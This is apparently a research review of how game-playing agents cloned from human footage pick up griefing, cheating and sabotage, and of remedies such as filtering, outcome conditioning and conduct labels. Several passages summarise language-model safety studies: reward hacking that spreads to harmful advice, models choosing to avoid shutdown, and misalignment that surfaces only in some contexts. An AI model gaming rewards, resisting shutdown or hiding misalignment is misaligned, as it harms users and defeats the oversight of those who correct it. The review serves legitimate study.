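A car may ram people because it copied a griefer, because it follows a line that ignores other cars, or because a designer wanted fiercer competition, and the ramming looks much the same in each case. Forza's developers have long been able to adjust how fiercely opponents compete without changing the players' data. When Engadget's reporter raised the difficulty in 2013, the opponents became more aggressive. A studio may even want a villain among the opponents, and Windows Central's writer hoped that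 Playground Games would leave bowie knife99 as it was.

The developer could distinguish the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Why the car hits people | What the developer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The recorded player did so | Retrain the Drivatar without that player's data |
| Optimising lap times | The fastest line takes no account of traffic | Keep the car control, but train the lines in traffic |
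| Tuning | A designer set the speed or aggression too high | Lower the setting and keep the trained driver |

Before any of this, the developer should check whether the car is unusual by comparing how many collisions it causes per race with the figures for other Drivatars at the same difficulty. Players in this test should not see the names. Turn 10 has shown that a Drivatar's name and driving can come from different sources, so the developer could also give the name bowie knife99 to an ordinary Drivatar and see whether players complain about that car too.

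Players can run a simpler test of copying in a fighting game. Siliconera likened Drivatars to the Ghost Battle mode of the Tekken series. Tekken 8, released in 2024, has a mode in which a computer opponent, or ghost, learns from one person's matches. A player could train one ghost while repeatedly crouching over every beaten opponent, a common taunt, and train a second while fighting the same way without the taunt. If only the first ghost taunted, the player's example would be the obvious explanation, because the taunt does nothing to help win the match.

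## Filtering: experiments with text and what they imply for footage

A developer could test whether recordings of griefers make an agent grief by training one version of the agent with those recordings and another without them. Nobody appears to have published such a test on gameplay footage, but researchers have run many on text. They remove toxic or dangerous passages from a language model's training data, or add more, and measure the effect. How far their results apply to footage depends on how closely griefing resembles toxic text.

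### Toxicity learned from the web

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave some of the best-known evidence that language models pick up toxic language from the web. They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue each first half 25 times. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored every continuation for rude or disrespectful language, and the team counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Even when the opening was harmless, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time, and the other four models did so 44% to 60% of the time.

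These percentages overstate how often the models were toxic. Each model had 25 attempts, and the openings were not typical of the web. Gehman and colleagues deliberately drew half of their sentences from text that the classifier rated toxic, so at least a third of the harmless openings were the first halves of toxic sentences. GPT-2 also wrote with no opening at all, which makes a fairer test of rate matching. It then produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts 33% of the time, which works out at

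1 − (1 − 0.33)^(1/25) = 0.016, or 1.6% per attempt.

The classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic. The theory of imitation predicts that the model will produce toxic text at a similar rate, and the two rates are of the same order of magnitude. The comparison is loose, though, because the model wrote at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the documents were much longer.

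Further training gave stronger evidence that the data was responsible. The figure fell from 33% to 9% after GPT-2 trained on additional web documents chosen for being non-toxic, and rose to 93% after it trained on toxic documents instead. Blocking a list of profanities and slurs lowered the figure only from 33% to 27%.

The models in this experiment came straight from training on text. Developers now usually follow that stage with post-training, in which the model learns from examples and comparisons of good answers. Fewer people therefore use the raw model, but it still has the problem. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes toxic behavior in language models as inherited from web data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that most developers filter this data only lightly, for example by excluding particular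 web addresses or explicit profanity. An agent trained by behaviour cloning alone, such as NitroGen, is closer to the raw models of 2020 than to a current chatbot.

### Removing text, and adding it

A filter shrinks the training set, so any change in the model might come from having less data rather than cleaner data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separated the two effects in small language models. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful made the model clearly less biased and slightly worse in general. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but reduced bias less.

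Removing toxic text can also make a model worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents above various toxicity scores. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity, even after further training on that task. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered average question-answering scores by 2.7%. The loss of data probably doesn't fully explain this drop, because a filter that kept well-written text removed 27% of the documents and raised the scores by 1.2%, whereas a toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered them by 2.0%.

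The filter for well-written text unexpectedly made models write more toxic text. The opposite filter, which removed the best-written documents, had the same effect, so there is no simple explanation. Developers of game agents often select footage for skill or a clean picture. Longpre's results suggest that they would have to measure how this selection changes an agent's conduct, because guessing is unreliable.

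Another approach is to keep the toxic text and correct the model afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They trained versions of it on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. Up to 20%, more 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic. But models trained with some 4chan text responded better to correction, and the best share was about 10%. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and one from Gehman and colleagues.

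| Correction | Toxigen: clean data | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Gehman's prompts: clean data | Gehman's prompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Li and colleagues think a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering can suppress it with little effect on the others.

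The figures for strong steering overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because the steering damaged its ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean model's. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since the damage was then about equal. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Gehman's prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gives more convincing evidence. This training left the 4chan model much less toxic than the clean model on both sets, with hardly any extra damage.

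The table's first row, where the bad data only does harm, would apply to a studio that releases a cloned policy without correcting it. If a studio plans to penalise griefing in later reinforcement learning, it might benefit from having some griefing in the footage, but that would need to be tested in a game.

Filtering has worked best at removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about this material, and about as well on other subjects. Attempts to teach them the material again, over 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of scientific text, largely failed. The models could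 still use a dangerous fact if someone included it in the question.

Filters against toxicity have been less dependable. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models. They speculate that a filter can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, but that a propensity such as toxicity does not depend on precise knowledge.

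If the same distinction applies to games, filters should work better on exploits than on griefing. A trick for duplicating items requires exact steps that only some recordings contain, and an agent that has never seen them is unlikely to manage the trick except by trial and error. Killing a villager requires only the button that kills zombies, so removing every villager killing from the footage should make the agent less likely to kill villagers but would leave it able to do so.

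Adding good examples may help more than removing bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes a language model behave like them. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave each one thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents, reduced this to 31%. Leaving that discussion in and adding roughly 1% synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9%. Adding a similar amount of text about badly behaved ones raised it from 45% to 51%.

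The synthetic text covered the same scenarios as these questions, which made the test easier. But on separate questions without matching text, good examples reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, filtering reduced them to 22%, and bad examples had no effect. Tice and colleagues' filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so the improvement from filtering cannot be attributed to removing bad examples alone. They trained only one model for each condition. Choosing between two written options is also far simpler than acting.

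For a game agent, the equivalent would be recordings of players who stand beside a villager and leave it alone. A small amount could have a large effect, because players are rarely near villagers. Suppose they stand beside one in 0.2% of the footage and strike it in 1.8% of those encounters. Adding recordings of harmless encounters equal to 1% of the footage would multiply the number of encounters by six, so the strike rate would fall to 0.3%. The added recordings would have to resemble the rest of the footage, because if they all came from one test village, the policy might learn restraint only there.

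Tice's synthetic documents often described an AI system that considered the harmful action and gave reasons for rejecting it. Footage also lacks this reasoning. A recording of a player walking past a chest does not show whether they thought about stealing from it.

### Small cheats that spread

Experiments with language models suggest that training on harmless misconduct can lead to harmful behavior, so developers may have reason to filter out even an exploit in a single-player game. In 2025, for *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues trained several models on over a thousand examples of cheating in small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The answers gamed the scoring but hurt nobody. The models then cheated in new settings, and one of them, GPT-4.1, also produced harmful answers unrelated to scoring, such as encouraging users to poison their husbands. In the same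 year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread after a model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks. Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI to the training data, but this did not prevent this kind of spread.

Taylor's models learned by imitating examples, as a cloned game agent does. But the spread from cheating to other misconduct may depend on associations that language models learn from text, where people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways. A policy trained only on footage would connect exploits with griefing only if the same players did both, or if the two looked alike on the screen. Game-TARS seems more exposed to this spread because it started from a model that had already learned from language.

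A team could fairly easily test whether footage of cheating makes an agent more aggressive. They could train OpenAI's Minecraft model further on recordings of players duplicating items in their own worlds, then count its attacks on villagers. Comparing it with a second copy, trained for equally long on ordinary play, would show how much of any increase came from the cheating.

Removing visibly bad examples does not always stop misconduct from passing between language models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes student models that trained on their own answers under the guidance of a misaligned teacher. The researchers discarded the 15% to 20% of answers that a judge rated incoherent or misaligned, but this hardly changed the outcome. For example, one student was misaligned in 39.6% of its test answers with the filter and 39.3% without it. The parallel to footage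 is loose, because the teacher influenced training on every remaining answer. Still, if a developer cuts only the moments when walls break from a griefer's footage, the agent can still learn to follow strangers home and dig under their houses.

Whether a filter appears to work can also depend on the test. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that removes training data predicted to cause misalignment. On multiple-choice questions, it did at least as well as the alternatives in all four models tested, but its benefit was unclear in tests of behavior. A game developer should therefore measure what the filtered agent does in live play, not only how well it predicts recorded actions. The test should also cover many kinds of server, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only in particular contexts. An agent that behaves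 well in a clean test world could still grief on a server that looks like the ones in griefers' videos.

### Where footage differs from text

Toxicity classifiers make mistakes even though readers can often recognise an insult from the sentence alone. Perspective API's ratings agreed with those of Gehman and colleagues on only 88% of a sample of 100 documents, and such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. Griefing is harder to filter because it depends on ownership and consent, which video often does not show.

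Game logs can supply some of the missing facts. *pixelLOG* (2026) describes a tool that records play on Minecraft servers for research. When a player breaks a block, the tool logs the player, the type of block and its location. The entry does not name the block's owner, but the tool also logs who places each block and where. A program could match the two records to find every case in which one player broke what another had built. The records would not show whether the players had agreed to this. Matching also would not work for the old videos that OpenAI's method uses, because those come without logs.

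Acceptable footage can teach bad conduct too. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that language models can give unsafe or discriminatory answers after training on data that was appropriate in its original context. According to the paper, checking samples one at a time may therefore not be enough. Minecraft footage could pose the same problem. A filter that judged each recording by its server's rules would rightly keep a raid that everyone had agreed to, but an agent trained on that recording might copy the raid where raiding is forbidden if it could not tell the servers apart.

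Correcting a model after training is also harder with footage than with text. In Li's experiment, a written instruction to be respectful reduced the 4chan model's Toxigen score from 49.5 to 29.1. NitroGen cannot follow instructions, and neither it nor OpenAI's cloned Minecraft policy learned from any written statement of how players should treat each other. Steering may still be possible, since Karvonen changed how well a chess model played by adding a vector to its activations. To steer conduct the same way, a developer would first need labelled examples of griefers and other players to find a direction that separates them.

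The problem is smaller than with text in one respect, because an agent that only presses game buttons can do no more than the game allows, whereas a language model can give dangerous advice on almost any subject. Server owners can also limit the damage without retraining the agent, for example by preventing it from breaking blocks that other players placed.

### What a detector would remove

Software for detecting griefers has worked better as an aid to human judgement than as a replacement for it. Blackburn and Kwak's model predicted the Tribunal's verdicts in League of Legends correctly about 80% of the time overall, and about 88% of the time where the volunteers had overwhelmingly agreed that a player was innocent. *Towards an Exploratory Visual Analytics System for Griefer Identification in MOBA Games* (2023) presents GrieferLens, a tool for the same type of team game that flags suspicious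 events and summarises players' movements so that people can label griefers faster. Experts helped its designers define six types of griefer. Experts' feedback on the tool was favourable, but the designers had not yet run larger user studies.

Cheating is easier to define, and *AntiCheatPT* (2025) reports error rates for a detector trained on Counter-Strike data. The detector caught 63.1% of the cheating examples in its test and cleared 96.8% of the honest ones. Of the examples it flagged, 85% involved cheating. But these figures imply that about 23% of the test examples involved cheating, which is probably far more than in ordinary play.

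Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings, 2% of which contain cheating, and the detector makes errors at the same rates as in its test.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 200 | 126 | 74 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 316 | 9,484 |
| All recordings | 10,000 | 442 | 9,558 |

Only 29% of the removed recordings contain cheating. A company that banned players on this evidence would punish about five honest players for every two cheaters. For filtering, the result is much more acceptable. The developer loses 4.4% of the data, and the share of cheating in the rest falls from 2% to

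(0.02 × 0.369) / (0.02 × 0.369 + 0.98 × 0.968) = 0.008, or 0.8%.

A perfect copy of the remaining players would still cheat in 0.8% of its games, as far as its controls allowed. To bring the share down to 0.1%, the detector would have to catch about 95% of the cheating. The researchers set a high alarm threshold to avoid false accusations. A developer who only wants cleaner data could lower it and accept losing more recordings of honest players. That loss matters more if the detector mistakes excellent aim for an aimbot, because it will then remove the players whom the developer most wants the agent to copy.

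Judging a player by several recordings would help. If a cheater cheats in all of them and the detector's errors are independent, the detector would flag at least two out of five recordings for 93% of cheaters and 1% of honest players. Removing everyone with two or more flags would then reduce the share of cheating to about 0.13%. In reality the errors would not be independent, because an honest player with unusual aim could trigger the detector repeatedly. But NitroGen's footage came from only 818 people, so its makers could check each flagged person by hand.

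Filtering a large collection need not take much computation. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a two-step filter, in which a keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents and a classifier examined the rest. The filter used less than 1% of the computation that training required. For footage, a program could first search titles and visible chat for words such as "trolling" or "raid", then have a vision model watch the videos it found. This would miss griefing that neither the title nor the chat mentions.

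### Keeping footage of griefers

Agents that play with people will meet griefers, and removing all griefing from the training footage could leave them unprepared. In Longpre's experiments, models trained on heavily filtered text were worse at identifying toxicity. A companion agent in Minecraft might similarly fail to tell an attack on its friend's house from renovation. It would also have no examples of people responding to griefing by calling for help, repairing the damage or leaving.

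With behaviour cloning, a developer could remove griefers' own recordings and keep those of victims and bystanders, which is harder to do with text. A language model ordinarily learns to predict every line of a quarrel, including the insults, whereas a cloned game policy learns only the actions of the person whose play was recorded. If a victim's recording shows a griefer breaking a wall, the griefer's actions are part of the policy's input, but the policy learns to do what the victim did. A filter that discarded every clip of a collapsing wall would also remove the victims' and bystanders' recordings of the event.

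The griefers' recordings may also be worth keeping if they are labeled. Li's results suggest that training on bad behavior can make it easier to suppress later, and a policy trained with conduct labels might learn to distinguish good play from bad.

But the detector above would label 37% of the cheating recordings as honest, so the policy would learn cheating as an example of good conduct. Li's models also benefited only after a correction that many game agents never receive. Even victims' recordings carry some risk, because victims sometimes take revenge. An agent that copied them could burn down a neighbour's house after mistaking an accident for an attack.

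An agent does not need to learn griefing to recognise it. The developer could use the griefers' recordings to train a separate detector, without training the agent's own policy to predict a griefer's next action. The detector would warn the agent or a human moderator when someone starts wrecking a house.

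## Conditioning on outcome and labelling conduct

A developer who keeps griefers' recordings can label each recording, train the policy with the labels as an extra input, and request the good kind of play when the agent is running. The easiest label to obtain is the result of the match, because most games already keep score. Using results as labels is called outcome conditioning, which was designed to make agents play better and changes their conduct only as a side effect.

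### Asking for a good result

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned the idea into a simple recipe. Their policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it reads a recording as a repeating sequence of three items: a number, an observation and an action. The number is the return-to-go, which is the total the player went on to score from that moment to the end:

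*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at moment *t*. Training is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the policy sees *R*ₜ before it predicts the action. It therefore learns what players did before a high score and what they did before a low one.

In a live game nobody knows the future score, so the developer gives the agent a target. After each action, the program subtracts the points earned from the target. If the target is 100 and the agent scores 10, the next input is 90.

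The method can learn good play from recordings of bad play. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 recordings of random moves, which rarely succeed. Ordinary cloning opened the door 1.4% of the time, and the Decision Transformer 71.8%.

A simpler related method, percentile behaviour cloning, sorts the recordings by score and clones only the best. It succeeded 69.9% of the time in the door test. On simulated movement tasks with plenty of data, cloning the top tenth averaged 57 and cloning everything averaged 40, while the Decision Transformer did about as well as cloning the top tenth. Data was scarce in the Atari game Pong, where 100 is a professional player's score. There, cloning the top tenth scored 2.5, cloning everything scored 85 and the Decision Transformer scored 106. The Decision Transformer had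 learned something useful from the weaker play that percentile cloning discarded.

### How the score changes the mix of conduct

Bayes' rule shows what either method does to misconduct. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal outcome-conditioned policy as

π(*a* | *h*, *g*) = *p*(*a* | *h*) × P(*g* | *h*, *a*) / P(*g* | *h*),

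where *h* is the history, *p* gives the players' own probabilities and *g* is the requested result. The fraction compares how often the result follows this action with how often it follows in general. An action that goes with the result becomes more common and one that goes against it becomes rarer. The same rule applies to whole recordings, with the type of player in place of the action.

Take a shooter in which 3% of players cheat. Suppose 20% of the cheats reach the top 1% of scores, but only 0.41% of honest players do. The share of cheats in the top 1% is then

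(0.03 × 0.20) / (0.03 × 0.20 + 0.97 × 0.0041) = 0.60, or 60%.

How strictly the developer selects makes a large difference. The next table keeps the same 3% of cheats and adds invented probabilities for two looser cut-offs.

| Recordings kept | Cheats who make the cut | Share of cheats among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 3% |
| Top half | 80% | 4.8% |
| Top tenth | 50% | 15% |
| Top hundredth | 20% | 60% |

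Sabotage goes the other way. Suppose 2% of players sabotage their own team and win 30% of their matches, while everyone else wins 50.4%. If the developer keeps only the wins, the share of saboteurs is

(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.504) = 0.012, or 1.2%.

Selecting winning recordings removes only some of the sabotage, because a saboteur with good teammates still wins fairly often. Sabotage is more common in the losing recordings, at about 2.8%. This matters for a studio that sets a low target score to get beatable opponents. If 15% of saboteurs finish in the bottom 1% of players, they make up 30% of that group, so an agent asked to play at that level would often imitate sabotage instead of a beginner's mistakes.

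Selecting for high scores can make griefing more common even though tearing down a stranger's house has no direct effect on the score. This is because the formula reflects any association between conduct and score, whatever the cause. In the earlier villager example, griefers were 2% of players. If half of them reach the target score because they are experienced, and a quarter of the other players do, griefers make up 3.9% of the successful players. Although hitting villagers earns no points, the chance of a first strike then rises from 1.8% to 2.5%.

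Only a game's publisher could measure the true share of cheats at the top of its leaderboard, by comparing the leaderboard with the accounts it later banned. Pearce and Zhu show that developers select by score in practice. They followed the best player on each Counter-Strike server and gave less weight to stretches of play without a kill. This second selection produced their strongest agent. Before further training on one expert's play, the agent sometimes fired at the chickens that wander around the map. Shooting a chicken does a good player almost no harm, so two rounds of selection by score had not removed the habit. They also had the network estimate a score that gave 1 point for a kill and took away 0.02 for a shot. If they had conditioned the agent on that score, 50 wasted shots would have cancelled out one kill.

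### Luck and missing examples

A high score can also come from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a game of three actions, each of which the recorded players choose a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among recordings that earned exactly 1, a third took the gamble. A policy asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

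(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17.

More data does not help, because the gambles that lost are never among the recordings that earned 1.

The same applies to risky exploits. An exploit might win the match half the time and otherwise get the player thrown off the server. If fair play also wins half the time, conditioning on a win leaves the exploit exactly as common as before. The method treats expulsion as no worse than an ordinary defeat, so the server's punishment doesn't discourage the agent.

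Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups chosen so that knowing a recording's group does not help to predict how the game will respond to an action. The groups therefore reflect players' choices rather than their luck. The policy trains on the average score of each recording's group instead of the recording's own score. With 1 as the best possible result, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.00 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. It would presumably not reduce cheating that works reliably, since a group of recordings of successful cheating has a high average score.

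A wallhack user's knowledge also looks like luck to an agent that cannot see through walls. Selecting top players for the training data could therefore teach the agent wallhack users' habits without giving it their results.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when outcome conditioning is safe to rely on. The game must respond to the same action in nearly the same way every time, the requested result must appear often enough in the data, and the target must stay consistent with the points already scored. With unlimited data, the agent's average score then falls short of the target by at most

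ε (1/α + 2) *H*²,

where *H* is the number of actions in an episode, α is the smallest share of recordings that reach the target from any starting position, and ε is the chance that the game departs from its usual response. Each action earns at most one point. A ten-minute match at 20 actions a second has *H* = 12,000. If 1% of recordings reach the target, the formula guarantees a score within a tenth of the maximum only when ε is below about one in 12 million.

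No online match is that predictable, because other people are playing. The formula describes the worst case, so an agent may still do well without the guarantee. But the Decision Transformer's good results are weak evidence about online play, because the usual test games are almost entirely predictable, as Paster and colleagues point out.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved that outcome conditioning cannot, in general, combine the good parts of different recordings. If every winner in the footage used an exploit at some point, an agent conditioned on winning will learn to exploit too, even when other recordings show a fair way through each part of the match. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls this the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers later variants designed to reduce it.

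Later work has also widened what a developer can ask for. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes a successor that conditions on future states and other features of a recording besides its score. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the Bayes formula for several results at once, each with its own target. A developer could therefore request a high score and zero acts of griefing, but someone would first have to count the acts of griefing in every recording.

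### Labels for conduct

Language-model researchers have tried labelling conduct directly. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small, 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens of text. In a method they call conditional training, they used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the text after each marker, so they started it with the "good" marker to get non-toxic text. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, they also stopped the model from producing either marker, so it could not switch to "bad" halfway through.

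The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. The model trained with labels was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, whereas the other methods tested on toxicity made models worse at this. Labels worked best when present from the start of training. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal information, the leak score was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half of training.

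There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The same classifier supplied the labels and graded the results, so both would miss any toxicity it cannot detect. Also, when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the labelled model resisted much better than the ordinary one, but its replies were still becoming more toxic after ten rounds.

The equivalent for footage would be a marker on every few seconds of play. Bayes' rule then applies with "good" as the requested result. A model that perfectly imitates the labelled footage will, when asked for "good" play, behave exactly like one that perfectly imitates the good footage alone, so in theory labelling produces the same conduct as filtering. The practical advantage of labelling is that the model can learn how the game works from all the footage. Korbak's comparison does not isolate this advantage,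 because the team filtered whole documents but labelled single sentences.

An automatic detector used to supply the labels will miss some misconduct. Suppose it marks 37% of villager strikes as good, the rate at which the Counter-Strike detector in the last section missed cheating, and never flags an innocent action. An agent asked for good play would then make a first strike at 0.7% of opportunities instead of 1.8%. After one strike, accidental or not, the chance of another would be 7.7% instead of 18.5%. Labelling reduces the feedback from accidental strikes but does not eliminate it, because some of the play marked "good" still comes from griefers.

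Labels need not cover all the training data. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 got good results against toxicity by marking only a fraction of the training text. If this carried over to games, a studio could pay people to review a sample of its footage and leave the rest unmarked. The agent would still learn griefing from the unmarked footage, but it would associate that griefing with having no marker, and it would always be run with the "good" marker.

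### Training against bad examples

Conditional training still teaches the policy to imitate griefers when given the "bad" marker. A developer who doesn't want this can instead train the policy to avoid the griefers' actions. Korbak and colleagues tested a version of this called unlikelihood training, which maximises the usual log π(*a*) for text marked good and α log(1 − π(*a*)) for text marked bad, where α sets the strength of the correction. If every strike on a villager is labelled "bad", the policy maximises this objective by giving those strikes zero probability.

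Unlikelihood training made the model the hardest to provoke into toxic replies, but the easiest of the labelled models to provoke into leaking personal information. When used against toxicity, it also badly damaged the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage.

Footage would probably make this damage worse, because most of what a griefer does is ordinary. Say players hold the forward key 90% of the time, griefers included, and a tenth of the footage carries a "bad" label. With α = 1, the training score for a probability *q* of pressing the key is

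0.82 log *q* + 0.18 log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = 0.82. The agent has learned to walk less because griefers walk. Labelling only the moment of the blow would avoid most of this, but it takes a much more careful labeller. A false label also does more harm here than in conditional training. There, an innocent act marked "bad" is one example fewer of good play. Here, the policy learns to avoid it.

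### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting needs a description of the bad behavior but no label for each example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took training data that contained a fault and added an instruction asking for that fault. One dataset consisted of programs written to pass a single visible test and fail otherwise, so the instruction asked for programs like that. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote more correct programs, and fewer that passed only the visible test, than a model trained without the instruction. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the fault, so training does less to teach the model to produce it unasked.

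The closest of their four experiments to griefing used 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried made the model less hostile afterwards than the comparison method, in which the model was trained normally and asked for good behavior only at the end. Blunt requests for a very mean and disrespectful reply worked better than milder ones, and a request for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work.

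The method is sensitive to the wording of the instruction. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution were correct, and changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked. Early tests also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the same idea independently, in a paper with the same main title. They trained models on insecure program code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models then misbehaved less on unrelated questions. *Conditional misalignment* repeated this with GPT-4.1 and found that the misbehavior returned under various instructions other than the one used in training, including a benign one.

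Only game agents that understand instructions could benefit, which rules out NitroGen and OpenAI's cloned Minecraft policy. Game-TARS follows written instructions, so its developers could add "ruin the game for the other players" to every video found by searching for "trolling". The search term is a crude label, so some of those videos would show harmless jokes. Wichers and colleagues found that adding such an instruction to data without the fault did little harm, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions. The greater risk is that the search misses some videos of griefing, since the agent would learn from them to grief unprompted.

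### Judging the agent's own play

All these methods label what people did. Developers can instead let the agent play and judge the result, as they do with chatbots. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tried this on an agent cloned from 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge, an online game for two teams of four. They wrote that such an agent will inevitably learn the undesirable behavior of "novice or malicious players", and compared this behavior to toxic text from a language model. Their experiment tested only a harmless choice, which of three launch pads the agent uses to leave its starting island.

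The cloned agent reached a pad in 56% of attempts and favored the middle one, as players do. Training it further on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%. The team then recorded the agent's own attempts and compared them in pairs. They used these comparisons to train a reward model that scores attempts, and trained the agent by reinforcement learning to raise its score. About 100 comparisons were enough for the reward model to predict more than 90% of new ones correctly. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many in under an hour. In this experiment, a program made the comparisons by a fixed rule, so they contained none of the disagreement that people would have about griefing.

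Reinforcement learning took about a day of play to teach the agent to use the left pad consistently. After the same time, it reached the right pad in only about 40% of attempts. Training on the selected recordings had produced an agent whose successful trips to the right pad almost never began on the right-hand side of the island, so reinforcement learning had few such trips to reward. The team solved this with preference fine-tuning, which cloned the fifth of the agent's attempts that the reward model scored highest before reinforcement learning began. This is percentile cloning with a learned judgement of conduct in place of the game's score.

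Rare misconduct creates a similar gap. If the agent griefs in 0.5% of its attempts, 100 comparisons of random pairs would include about one example on average, and the reward model would learn little about what griefing looks like. A developer would have to set up situations likely to prompt griefing, such as placing a villager next to an armed agent, and have people compare what happens. The agent would also need to practise with other players or stand-ins, since it can't grief anyone on an empty server.

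### Combining labels and scores

Developers want agents that play both well and fairly, so they are likely to select for skill even if they also label conduct. The Counter-Strike detector could supply the labels for the earlier example of a shooter with 3% cheats. It misses 36.9% of cheats and clears 96.8% of honest players. These rates give the following numbers for 10,000 recordings.

| Selection | Recordings kept | Of which cheats | Share |
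|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Marked honest | 9,500 | 111 | 1.2% |
| Top 1% by score | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Top 1% and marked honest | 61 | 22 | 36% |

A detector that works fairly well on ordinary footage fails on the highest-scoring footage, because selecting by score concentrates the cheaters it misses. It would have to catch over 99% of all cheaters to bring their share in the last row down to 1%. The real figures could be better, because the most successful cheaters may be the easiest to spot, or worse, because the best honest players are the most likely to be mistaken for cheaters.

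Strict selection leaves only 61 recordings in the last row. A person could watch them all, but they are far fewer than the 300 that Jelley's team selected for their launch pads.

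## What people judge humanlike, and whether it includes vice

Many developers want game agents to be humanlike. This aim can conflict with removing misconduct, depending on what they mean by "humanlike". They may mean that the agent is statistically close to recorded play, so that it moves, aims and fights much as people do. They may also mean that observers take it for human, or that it acts as a decent player would and respects what players expect of each other.

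Papers on cloned agents often use "humanlike" to mean statistically close to human play. Farhang and colleagues, for example, compared their Fortnite clones with people by how much the player turned the camera before and after finding the target. They squared the size of each turn and averaged the results. The clones came closer to the human figures than a hand-written bot did. The comparison did not use human judges or measure conduct.

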